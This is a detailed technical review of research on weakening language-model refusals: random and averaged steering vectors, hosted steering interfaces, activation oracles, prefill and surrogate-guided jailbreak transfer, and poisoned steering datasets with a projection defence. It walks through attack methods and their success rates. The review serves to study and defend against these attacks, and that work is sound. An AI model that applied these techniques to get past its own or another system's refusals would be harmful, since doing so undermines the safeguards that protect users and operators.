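A push as long as the activation itself would therefore move the refusal component by only about 1.6% of the activation's length, and half the time it would move it toward refusal. Fewer than one random vector in ten billion would have a cosine above 0.1 with the direction opposite to refusal. The overlap would still be small if refusal occupied several dimensions. With five, the largest number Wollschläger and colleagues found in their cones, a random vector would typically have about 3.5% of its length inside that space.

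Such small shifts could still make the model answer a request it was already close to answering, and this may explain some of the more fragile requests. But if all that matters is how far a vector moves the model along one direction, a vector that works on a hard request should also work on nearly every easier one. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this sort.

They also compared the harmful features with a known refusal direction, found cosines near zero, and concluded that steering does not work through simple overlap with that direction. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because near-zero cosines rule out a large overlap but not a small, consistent lean away from refusal, with cosines only 0.02 or 0.03 from zero.

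Studies of ordinary steering vectors, which developers compute to change a model's style or behaviour, suggest that the refusal direction is part of the explanation. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), researchers removed the component along the refusal direction from such vectors before adding them to Qwen models of several sizes. This reduced the vectors' effect on the success of two prompt-based jailbreaks but did not eliminate it. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), researchers trained a direction to capture whatever in a steering vector weakens safety, rather than starting from the refusal direction. Removing the trained direction preserved both safety and the vector's intended use. Neither study used random vectors, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that adding a vector can weaken refusal through directions other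 than the standard refusal direction.

Korznikov and colleagues favour the explanation that a random push disrupts the computation that produces the refusal. Their main evidence is that random steering worked best in the early and middle layers and had much less effect in later ones. However, the effect of deliberate steering along refusal directions also depends on the layer, so this pattern is not enough to tell whether a random push works by disruption or by a small shift along a refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations vary along only a few dimensions at the token where models decide whether to refuse, which fits disruption somewhat better. If Llama 3.1 is similar, a random push lies almost entirely outside those dimensions and moves the activation to values it seldom took during training.

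A simpler effect may also contribute. Llama, like most current models, rescales each activation to a standard size before every attention and MLP step. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one of equal length makes the activation √2 times as long. Rescaling then shrinks everything that was there before, including the refusal component, to about 71% of its former size. This is a much bigger change than a shift of 1.6%, but it is the same for every random vector of a given length, so it cannot explain why different vectors make the model comply with different requests. Rescaling could bring fragile requests close to the point of compliance, while the vector's direction determines which of them the model answers. The experiments do not separate these effects.

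### From one success to a general attack

Random vectors are a poor tool for an attacker with many requests, since each one that succeeds tends to work only for specific requests. Korznikov and colleagues made them more general by taking 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request, for bomb-making instructions, averaging them, and scaling the average back to the original length. On the other 99 requests, across the models they tried, the averaged vector produced harmful replies about four times as often as single random vectors did.

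Averaging helps if the successful vectors have something in common. Suppose that each consists of a small part that favours compliance, the same in all 20, and a much larger part that is random. In the average, the common part stays as it was, while the random parts point in different directions and mostly cancel, leaving a remainder about 1/√20 as long. Scaling the average back to full length then enlarges the common part. If each of n vectors has a cosine of m with the common direction, the average has a cosine of

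√n·m / √(1 + (n − 1)m²)

When m is small, this is close to m√n, so 20 vectors can raise the cosine by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5.

If the refusal component alone decides the outcome, and one random vector in ten succeeds on the chosen request, then the successful vectors are the tenth that point furthest away from refusal. In 4,096 dimensions, their average cosine with the direction opposite refusal is about 0.027. The average of 20 such vectors has a cosine of about 0.12 with that direction. Adding this averaged vector, scaled to the activation's length, would therefore move the refusal component by about 12% of that length, which is far more likely to matter than the average 2.7% from a single successful vector.

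The part that the 20 vectors share could be the refusal direction, another direction that weakens refusal, or a quirk of the one request used to select them. A quirk of that request would not carry over to 99 unseen requests, so wherever the averaged vector did better than random ones, the vectors must have shared something more general.

The success rate does not grow in proportion to the cosine, so it is a coincidence that the cosine can rise 4.5 times and compliance rose about four times. That rise in compliance is an average, and the results varied widely between models. The rate rose elevenfold on Falcon3 7B, from 5.7% to 63.4%, and doubled to 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B. On Qwen2.5 32B, the averaged vector did worse than random ones. The 20 vectors may have succeeded on that model in unrelated ways, so that averaging cancelled whatever made each of them work. The cause could also be a strength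 that suited the first request but not the others.

These rates aren't comparable with the 4.6% and 3.8% from the earlier test, because the researchers chose the averaged vector's strength to get the most compliance on the first request, rather than to protect the model's abilities. Since the averaged vector doubled the rate on Llama 3.1 70B, single random vectors must already have reached about 25% there. Using such a high strength can reduce the model's abilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors got the most compliance with the bomb-making request, 18%, at more than twice the strength that had left the model's MMLU score nearly intact. The judge rejected incoherent text, so the 63.4% on Falcon excludes it, but that rate is little evidence of how well the steered model would do a difficult task.

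Seeing inside the model is still a large advantage. The vector trained on a single prompt in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reached 93.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. That study used a different set of requests, so the gap is only approximate. The averaged vector's effect also varied so much between models that an attacker could not know in advance whether it would help.

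### Are the replies enough?

Korznikov and colleagues call the averaged vector a black-box attack because it requires no weights, gradients or token probabilities. This is correct for the search itself, since the attacker can tell from the reply whether a vector has worked. But the researchers ran the search on open models and set the steering strength as a multiple of the average activation length they measured at each layer. An attacker with write-only access cannot measure that average.

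The missing measurement is probably more an inconvenience than a barrier. Strength is a single number, and an attacker can get a good idea of whether it is right from the replies, because the model keeps refusing if it is too low and writes nonsense if it is too high. A blind attacker would need extra trials to find the right strength, and more if they also had to choose the layer. The number of extra trials is unknown because the researchers did not run the whole attack without measurements.

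The researchers did try a simpler attack on a public service, Goodfire's interface, which let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B with named features. They chose a feature labelled "brand identity", which had been highly effective in their own tests. At the service's default settings, the steered model wrote a scam email, a phishing email and a blackmail message, among other things. It often noted that the text was only an example or a piece of fiction before complying.

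This case study shows that a customer could get harmful text from a hosted model with a single harmless-looking feature. Goodfire had removed dangerous features but left "brand identity" in place, and its input and output filters did not stop the five replies given as examples. The researchers report no success rate, and they found the feature through a large search outside the service. They never tested the averaged vector on the service.

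Goodfire has deprecated its steering interface, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Neuronpedia still lets users supply their own vectors. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a signed-in user can make 240 steering requests an hour, which would slow down a random search but not prevent it, and each request returns both the normal and the steered reply. The platform offers more than 20 models for live use, and Neuronpedia announced steering for Llama 3.3 70B in its *Fall Update*.

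The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that runs researchers' experiments on large open-weight models. Its users can work with activations, gradients and parameters, so they have nearly full access during a run. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists reading tools, including one that translates a model's activations into plain English.

Companies that host models usually don't let customers read or change activations. Ko, Fang and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v0*, point out that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, gives little control over a model's internal states, and they supply a plug-in that adds it. *vLLM Lens* describes another plug-in, which accepts steering vectors and returns activations separately for each request, even when the server processes several requests together. A company that installed such a plug-in and passed its options on to customers would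 let them both read and change activations. It could also accept steering vectors without returning activations, which would give customers write-only access.

Random steering would matter most on a service that accepted arbitrary vectors for a closed model, returned no activations and did not filter replies. Neither Neuronpedia nor NDIF is such a service. Both host open-weight models, so an attacker can prepare a vector on a downloaded copy instead of guessing. An attacker with full access has more direct options than steering, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) also argues, but a customer who can only submit vectors does not. For now, the random-vector results matter more immediately to operators, who may weaken a model's refusals by accident when they steer it for ordinary purposes.

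### Reading without writing

An attacker who can only read activations needs a tool to interpret them. One candidate is an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The user copies activations from the target model and adds them to the oracle's own activations at a row of placeholder tokens:

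h' = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

Here v is an activation from the target, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The oracle receives the direction of the target's activation, scaled to suit its own activation. Steering uses the same kind of addition, but here the attacker does it inside a model they control and leaves the target unchanged.

*Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* applies the method to refusals. The target was Qwen3-8B, and the oracle was the same model with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. The experimenter ran 100 harmful requests through the target, recorded activations at one layer halfway through it, and asked the oracle about them without showing it the requests. A judge scored the oracle's replies:

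score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/10

Refusal is 1 if the reply refuses and 0 if it does not, and the two ratings run from 1 to 5. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing reply scores 1, or 100%. The results below use the more successful of two ways of questioning the oracle.

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The request as text, without the adapter | 1.9% |
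| The request as text, with the adapter | 12.7% |
| Activations from the whole request | 16.3% |
| Activation from the best single token of the formatted request | 37.5% |
| Activation from the best single token of the target's reply | 36.8% |

The adapter weakened the model's refusals somewhat, but not enough to account for the highest scores. The few requests that the target had answered don't account for them either. When the experimenter kept only replies in which the target had fully refused, the last figure in the table barely changed, at 36.6%.

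There are two explanations. The target may work out harmful content before it refuses, and the oracle then reads that content from the activations. Or the oracle may recover only the request and answer it from its own knowledge. The oracle's safety training dealt with text requests, so a request injected as an activation might not trigger a refusal. Under this second explanation, the injection is an unusual jailbreak of the oracle.

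The experimenter sees the result from refused replies as evidence that the oracle reads harmful content, because those activations come from the target's reply and not from the request. That evidence is weak because attention carries information about the request into every token of the reply, so the oracle could have recovered the request from those activations too. The high score also came from a single position, the first token after the model's written reasoning, which is usually just a line break. The same activations scored 0.5% with the other way of questioning the oracle.

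A single activation also seems unlikely to hold a full set of instructions. The oracle had the same underlying weights as the target, so it already contained whatever the target had learned in training. More plausibly, the activation supplied the topic, perhaps with some of the target's reasoning about it, and the oracle generated the rest. The experiment did not test which explanation is correct.

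The scores are probably too high. The judge, also Qwen3-8B, gave full marks to a reply that only stated that the answer would be a recipe for a bomb, and to another about the wrong subject. The experimenter notes that such errors are most likely with single-token activations, which tend to produce short replies, and both of the highest scores come from single tokens. Of the replies to harmful how-to requests that the experimenter quotes, the two most detailed came from activations for the whole request, where the mean score was only 16.3%.

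*Activation Oracles* provides stronger evidence that an oracle can read information from activations that it did not learn in training. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, which also appears in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a model uses a secret word internally but avoids disclosing it. The oracle's training never included the secret, so a correct answer must come from the activations. The oracle recovered secrets better than every earlier method that works from a model's internals, and it needed only one question, while some of those methods needed several stages. But a secret word is far shorter than a set of instructions, and these models were hiding planted information rather than refusing harmful requests.

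Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to find something does not show that the target's activations lack it. A provider might build such blind spots into an oracle it offers customers, but this would not hinder an attacker who receives the raw activations and can train their own oracle.

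Reading activations is useful to an attacker only if the target contains information that the attacker's own model lacks. The Qwen3-8B experiment could not show this benefit because the target and the oracle shared the same underlying model. This also made the oracle's task easier, since the two represent information in much the same way. A more capable closed model would contain more information that the attacker lacks, but the attacker would first need an oracle that can interpret that model's activations.

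## Can someone who can only send text produce the same effect?

An ordinary chat user can't see a model's activations or add a vector to them. But the model computes its activations from the text it receives, so some prompt might put it in the same state as steering does. Mishra and colleagues proved in April 2026 that almost surely no prompt does so exactly. Their proof doesn't rule out text-only attacks, because a prompt can get a harmful answer without reproducing the steered state.

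### Why no prompt matches a steered state

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, though the number is enormous. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10^102 prompts of just 20 tokens. Even without a length limit, prompts would be countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Activations are lists of real numbers, and the points in a continuous space cannot be numbered this way. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token position, so prompts can produce only scattered points in the space of possible activations.

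A steered activation could still land on one of those points if the steering vector happened to equal the gap between two of them. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues measure the mismatch between a steered state and the state that some other prompt produces without steering:

g = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

Here r + v is the steered activation at one token of the attacker's prompt, and r′ is the activation from the candidate prompt. The mismatch g is zero only if these two activations are identical. It is a real-analytic function of the model's weights and v, which means that a power series describes it exactly near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area.

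If v is zero, g compares two ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so g is not zero everywhere. Weights and a vector drawn at random therefore have probability zero of producing a match for any given pair of prompts. Because there are only countably many pairs, the probability that at least one of them matches is also zero. Real models have trained weights, but Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that a finite number of training steps preserves the property.

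Attackers don't usually draw their vectors at random either. A difference-of-means vector comes from the same weights as the activations it changes, so the two might be related in a way that produces a match. Mishra and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. Because the vector is an average of activations, g is still real-analytic, and it is enough to find one set of weights for which the match fails. They construct such weights by assuming that the prompts behind the vector vary in length and never all have the same token at the same position. The second assumption is doubtful for chat models, because the chat format puts the same tokens at the start and end of every prompt. The proof can probably be repaired, but as written it does not quite cover the usual way of computing a refusal direction.

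The third theorem concerns a vector chosen to force a match. Suppose the steered model's activation at one token would be (3, 1) without the vector, and another prompt produces (1, 4). Adding (−2, 3) makes the two identical. At the next token, the steered model's activation might be (2, 2) before the vector is added, and the other prompt's might be (0.5, 3). These differ by (−1.5, 1), so adding (−2, 3) again doesn't make them match. Mishra and colleagues proved that the activations almost surely diverge at the next token. A prompt would have to match at every token to reproduce a whole steered reply.

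### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. They steered each model in two ways, by subtracting its refusal direction and by adding a vector for an "evil" personality, with ten prompts for each.

The researchers first tried to work backwards from activations to text. They used an algorithm called SipIt, which takes the activations of an unknown prompt and tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the first activation. It keeps that token and moves on to the second position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token on steered activations for every model and prompt. When the researchers accepted the closest token at each position instead of an exact match, they mostly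 got the original prompt back, and the unsteered model responded to it as it normally would.

This search was almost certain to fail because it required text to reproduce the steered activation at the first position. Without steering, the activation there depends only on the first token, so a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can produce only 128,000 different activations, and steering moves the activation away from the one the original token produces. The method also assumes that the replacement prompt is as long as the original, and an attacker would not accept either restriction.

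The next experiment allowed longer prompts. Showing a model many examples of harmful requests with compliant answers can lead it to answer another one. The researchers put between 1 and 64 such examples before a harmful request, using answers that the steered model had written, and measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones. On Llama 3.2 1B, the activations were closest to the steered ones when the prompt had no examples. They moved further away as the researchers added examples, yet the model refused much less often with 32 or 64 examples. On the other two models, the distance barely increased. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector bypass refusal through different internal mechanisms.

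Distance is an imprecise measure for that conclusion, because 64 examples change the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, steering moves a refused request from (3, 1) to (1.5, 1), and the model complies because the first number is now below 2. The model would comply with a prompt that produces (1.4, 5) for the same reason, even though that point is much further from (1.5, 1) than the original request is. The experiment did not measure the refusal component separately.

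The rise in success is uncertain too. The researchers tested only ten requests and counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. In their sample replies to a request for a hacking program, the model given 32 examples invites the user to write the program, and the model given 64 describes a program that promotes network security. Both replies would probably count as successes.

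Mishra and colleagues also failed with an automatic prompt optimiser and with tuned vectors placed before the prompt in place of real words. In their simplest and most informative attempt, they included a steered reply in the prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model did so word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. Copying gives an attacker nothing new, since the harmful text was already in the prompt, but the result shows that a model can write identical text from different internal states.

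### What the theorem leaves open

The reasoning that distinguishes prompted states from steered ones also implies that two paraphrases of a harmful request almost surely produce different activations, yet a model may well refuse both. An attacker wants a certain kind of answer, which a model can give from many different states. The theorem covers only exact equality between states, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

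The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. With 16 bits per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. There are far too few 20-token prompts for an accidental match to be plausible. But there are more 4,000-token prompts than possible activations, so some of them must share an activation at their last token, and the proof, which treats matches as impossible, no longer applies. This doesn't help an attacker in practice, because they could not search that many prompts and would still need to match the rest of the reply. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of Llama 3.2 1B compressed to 4-bit numbers and again found no match.

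Imitating a prompt by changing activations is easier than imitating an activation change with a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows that one can write any prompt's effect on a reply as a change to the activations of the reply's tokens. That change differs from token to token and depends on the weights and the whole text, while a steering vector stays fixed. Someone who could change every activation freely could therefore imitate any prompt, but it does not follow that someone who can only send text could imitate any activation change.

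*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a more exact comparison for a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions and with all other activations held fixed, adding the right vector to one existing token gives the head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given it. The match holds for certain activations at the position receiving the head's output, and the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from them. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error grew with distance, and longer prompts were generally harder to match. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that the equivalence extends to a whole model generating text freely.

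Their second finding matters more to a text-only attacker. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there, then let the model continue unsteered. Across four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. The safety tests pushed models toward refusal, the opposite of an attack. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused without further steering. Zhu and Zhu could not tell whether the altered activations or the words already written carried the effect forward. If the words carry much of the effect, an attacker might get a similar result by choosing the response's opening word.

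### Forcing the first word

Mishra and colleagues tested this by making each reply begin with an ordinary word that often opens a helpful answer, then letting the model continue. They compared this method with steering on 572 harmful requests and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | No attack | First word forced | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
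| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent-adversarially trained | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On Llama 3 8B, forcing one word came within about six points of steering. Other researchers had put the model in the last row through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep behaving safely while someone disturbs its activations. Forcing one word never worked on this model, but steering still removed the refusal phrases from 91% of replies. A developer who tested it only with forced openings would have badly underestimated what an attacker with write access could do. The model may still be vulnerable to other text attacks, since forcing one word is a crude attack and Mishra and colleagues tried no stronger prompts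 on it.

Phrase counting makes the two attacks look more alike than they probably are. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% by this measure with no attack, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' judge rated none of the same model's replies to 100 harmful requests as compliant. A forced opening also makes the usual refusal phrases less likely, whatever the rest of the reply contains. In the study of vectors trained on a single prompt, which used a judge to check for harmful content, a compliant opening reached only 30% on Llama 3.1 8B. The requests and the forced words differed between the studies, but the gap is so wide that many of the replies behind the 98.1% probably contained little real help.

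Setting the first word also takes slightly more than text-only access, because the attacker has to write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 prefilling strategies and found the approach consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic openings but not ones tailored to them. On a hosted service, the company decides whether users can prefill. If they can't, they can only ask the model to begin with a certain word, and the model can decline.

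### Text against steering on the same model

A text-only attacker can still use a surrogate model's activations to help find prompts that weaken refusal, then send those prompts to the target. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between two kinds of transfer that such an attacker may need, from one request to another on the same model and from one model to another.

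It helps to know how well a prompt works on the model it was optimized on before asking whether it works on another. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) used both text and direct intervention against the same refusal direction in Llama 2 7B Chat. For the text attack, they searched for a suffix, a string of tokens to put after any request, that would shrink the refusal component of the activations. They then tested it on requests not used in the search.

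The most successful suffix scored 91% on phrase matching, which checks replies for common refusal phrases, and ablating the direction inside the model scored 98%. On HarmBench's own judge, which checks for harmful content, the suffix scored 1% and ablation 62%. The suffix removed refusal phrases almost as well as ablation did, but it almost never produced harmful content. Without a suffix, 39% of replies passed the phrase test and none passed the judge.

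The short search may explain part of this gap. With the same number of steps, GCG, which targets the model's output rather than its activations, also scored zero with the judge, although its published result on this model, from longer runs, is 88%. Still, the search reduced the refusal component as intended, and this did not lead to harmful answers.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) shows a smaller version of the same gap. It optimised suffixes on activations and used a language model to rewrite them as readable text during the search. On sets of about 20 requests, these suffixes scored 60% to 90% by phrase matching but 5% to 45% with the HarmBench judge. The lowest scores were on kinds of request that the search had not included.

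### Moving prompts between models

Cakar and colleagues did not try their suffixes on other models, but *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between three open models. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse. The best probes were right on more than 99% of test prompts, using activations from well before the model's last layer. The researchers then used the probes to guide AutoDAN, an existing method that repeatedly rewords a hand-written jailbreak template and keeps the most promising versions. Ordinary AutoDAN scores each version by how likely the model is to begin its reply by complying. With a probe, the attacker needs to run only the first part of the model.

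On Qwen3.6 27B, the largest model, attacks using the best probes succeeded on 82% of 100 requests, compared with 89% for ordinary AutoDAN and zero for the unmodified template. Probes about a sixth of the way through the model cut the search time per round by 60% to 72%. A GPT-5-mini judge scored the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

The table shows the results of trying the finished prompts on another model. The researchers used six or eight probes per pair, at different layers, and the last column gives the average and range.

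| Prepared on | Sent to | Template alone | Ordinary AutoDAN | Probe-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 34% | 28% (17–49%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 15% (7–30%) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 61% | 65% (41–81%) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 29% (10–38%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 66% | 55% (32–74%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 27% | 26% (4–50%) |

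The best probe beat ordinary AutoDAN for every pair, but the average probe did so clearly for only one. An attacker who cannot test many prompts on the target has to choose a probe in advance. Layer 10 would have been a good choice on both Qwen models but a poor one on Llama. Accuracy was similar across much of each network while transfer varied widely, so an accurate probe may not be useful.

Collu and colleagues also tested whether the probe was guiding the search by reversing it on the two smaller models, so that the search favoured prompts the probe rated as likely to be refused. The attack still succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on the model the probe came from, about as often as before. On those models, repeated rewording and the final check for a successful reply accounted for most of the attack's success. They did not run the reversed search on Qwen3.6 27B, where the choice of layer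 made a large difference and the probe probably mattered more.

The clearest transfer to a closed model is in *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (Cahyono, 2026). The method's acronym, STEER, is misleading because it adds no vector to the target. It finds the words in a harmful request that contribute most to a surrogate model's refusal component and replaces them with words from other languages, in which the surrogate has had less safety training. Cahyono prepared prompts on six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three sets of requests, and sent them unchanged to an OpenAI model. The target was probably GPT-4o-mini. Cahyono names it in the abstract and results table but names GPT-4o in the main text, and also used GPT-4o to rephrase requests and judge replies.

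The prompts drew a harmful reply 35.5% of the time, averaged over the 18 combinations of surrogate and request set, compared with 29.3% for GCG and 13.9% for random word replacement. Cahyono attributes the transfer to a refusal direction shared by models with similar safety training. The higher rate than random replacement fits that explanation, but GCG did nearly as well without using the refusal direction.

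The rephrasing is another possible cause. Before the search began, GPT-4o reworded each request in less direct language. On the surrogates, success often depended on this step. Without it, success on the AdvBench requests fell from 79% to 38% for Llama 3 8B. Cahyono did not test the reworded requests alone on the OpenAI model, so it is unclear how much of the 35.5% depended on reading activations.

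### Activation attack or prompt attack?

These methods are arguably activation attacks, because the attacker sets a goal in terms of activations and judges each prompt by how far it moves them. On Llama 3 8B, Cahyono found that the refusal component averaged +3.6 for prompts the model refused and −1.2 for those it did not, so a successful prompt shifts the same quantity that steering does. But this evidence applies only to the surrogate model. None of these studies measured whether the transferred prompts moved the target's refusal component, and an outsider cannot measure it in a closed model.

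The target model only reads a prompt, so the company that runs it can filter or log that prompt, or train the model to refuse similar ones. These measures would not reveal a vector that a customer uploads or a change to a shared KV cache. Two reviews of jailbreaking make a similar distinction. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) excludes attacks that need the target's internals but includes prompts prepared using a surrogate model's internals. *SoK* (2026) lists the use of internal features as another way to search for a jailbreak.

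These are best understood as prompt attacks that the attacker prepares using a surrogate model's activations. A company cannot stop them by hiding its own model's activations, because the attacker doesn't need those activations. Using the surrogate's activations reduces the compute needed to search for a prompt and, for some pairs of surrogate and target models, improves transfer to the target.

### Closed models

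Attacks tend to transfer less well between models with different designs, and to closed or strongly safety-trained models, according to *SoK*. The best recent result on closed models is in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They used open surrogate models to prepare natural-sounding additions to harmful requests, and reached success rates of 46.7% on GPT-4.1 and 18.7% on GPT-5, both released in 2025. Despite the title, their search used the probabilities a surrogate assigns to text, not its activations.

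On GPT-4.1, a method that only sends prompts and reads replies scored 43.3%, nearly as high as the paper's own method. On GPT-5, the paper's method scored 18.7%, and every older method it lists scored zero. The 18.7% depended heavily on one search setting, which could lower the score to 1.7%. The researchers compared settings on GPT-5 itself, so an attacker would need similar trial and error. A separate content filter also blocked many replies after GPT-5 had begun to comply, so the 18.7% measures the whole service rather than the model alone.

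Defences against transferred prompts have also improved, at least on small models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports tests of a defended version of Llama 3 8B against prompts transferred from other models. The researchers reviewed every reply that the automatic check flagged and found no usable harmful content. Most variants of the defence produced replies that appeared to comply but contained nothing usable more often than they produced open refusals. A phrase count would have recorded those empty replies as successful attacks.

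Cahyono, Collu and colleagues, and Cakar and colleagues did not test their activation-guided prompts on any closed model released in 2026. Ordinary prompt attacks give some idea of how hard such models are to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the share of attempts that at least four of five judges ruled harmful was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1.

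## Can a shared steering vector, dataset or component carry the attack?

An attacker with supplied-file access never contacts the target model, whereas even a text-only attacker has to send it text. They prepare a file on their own copy of an open-weight model, then publish it for someone who runs the same model to install. The file might be a steering vector, a dataset for computing one, or a sparse autoencoder. The attacker could instead publish a whole altered model, but a victim who installs a small add-on keeps the developer's original weights and may worry less.

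### A poisoned steering dataset

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* tested this kind of attack on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, the researchers prepared vectors for four harmless styles: Spanish, French, lowercase letters and bold text. Each combination of model and style had its own dataset of 20 text pairs. Each pair contained a request with a style instruction and the same request without it. The difference of means between the two groups gives the style vector.

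The attack replaced 4% to 6% of the tokens, mostly with near-synonyms such as "poetry" for "poem", and left the style instructions unchanged. On 100 harmful requests, the resulting vectors produced harmful replies 20% to 55% of the time. Vectors from the original texts, added at the same strength, did so less than 11% of the time in seven of the eight combinations. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote and counted incoherent ones as safe.

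Such small edits can have a large effect because the vector is an average. Shifting one text's activation moves the vector by only a twentieth as much, but many small shifts in the same direction add up, while the differences between the original texts mostly cancel out. The clean vectors had cosine similarities of at most 0.10 with the direction that weakens refusal. After the edits, the similarities averaged 0.22 to 0.59, depending on the combination.

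The vector can still work as advertised at these values. On Llama with the lowercase style, the cosine was 0.48 and the success rate 55%. A cosine of 0.48 means that the vector's component along the harmful direction is 48% of its length, so the component perpendicular to it is √(1 − 0.48²), or about 88%. On harmless requests, the poisoned vectors produced the intended style about as often as the clean ones, and the largest changes were increases. The exception was the lowercase vector for Gemma. Even its clean version produced lowercase text only 14% of the time and harmful replies 25% of the time, so a user who tried it would probably have discarded it.

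The attacker in this study also supplies a certificate that lets the victim confirm that the published vector was computed from the published texts. This check would expose an attacker who altered the vector after computing it. Here the attacker altered the texts first and then computed the vector correctly, so the certificate is valid even though the vector is harmful. Reading the texts also offers little protection, since a language model asked to look for tampering flagged only 17 of 960 altered texts.

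The success rates may be slightly high because the researchers recommended the steering strength that produced the most harmful replies without spoiling the style, and they describe no separate set of requests for choosing it. They also computed and tested each vector on the same model, so it is unknown whether the altered texts would still work if a victim used them to compute a vector for a different model.

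A victim who never makes a harmful request loses little by installing such a vector. The harm comes when the victim offers the steered model to other people and some of them make requests it should refuse. But those people could get the same answers from their own copy of a small open model with its refusals removed. The attack therefore matters most when the victim's system has something a plain copy lacks, such as private data or the ability to act through other software.

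### Removing the refusal component

The study also tested a defence, which removes the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:

v' = v − (v·r)r

This is the formula for directional ablation, where r is again the unit-length refusal direction. But the user applies it once to the downloaded vector rather than to the model's activations, which leaves the model's own refusals in place.

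Take the model from the first section, which refuses whenever the first number of its activation exceeds 2. Its refusal direction is (1, 0), and a harmful request produces (3, 1). Suppose a vector advertised as a Spanish setting is (−1.5, 2). Adding it gives (1.5, 3), and the model answers the harmful request in Spanish. For this vector, v·r is −1.5, so

v' = (−1.5, 2) − (−1.5)(1, 0) = (0, 2)

Adding the cleaned vector gives (3, 3). The model refuses again, and it still answers harmless requests in Spanish.

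In the experiments, this step closed on average about 82% of the gap in success rate between the poisoned and clean vectors. If a poisoned vector succeeded 50% of the time and a clean one 10%, the step would lower the poisoned vector's rate to about 17%. The frequency of the intended style changed by at most nine percentage points. Clean vectors that worked properly hardly changed, so a user could apply the step to every downloaded vector without first checking whether it is suspicious. The user does need to run the model on harmful and harmless requests to find r.

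Part of the remaining 18% may come from other directions that affect refusal. The formula removes only one, and Wollschläger et al. and Piras et al. found several in some models. The estimate of r is also an average over a limited set of requests, so a poisoned vector can keep a component along the true direction after the formula removes the estimated one. The vector may also disrupt refusal less specifically, as random vectors seem to do.

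Some of the remainder could be chance. With 100 requests and a success rate near 10%, the sampling error is about three percentage points. In the combination where poisoning raised the rate by only 19 points, that is about a sixth of the increase. The researchers did not test how much each of these causes contributed.

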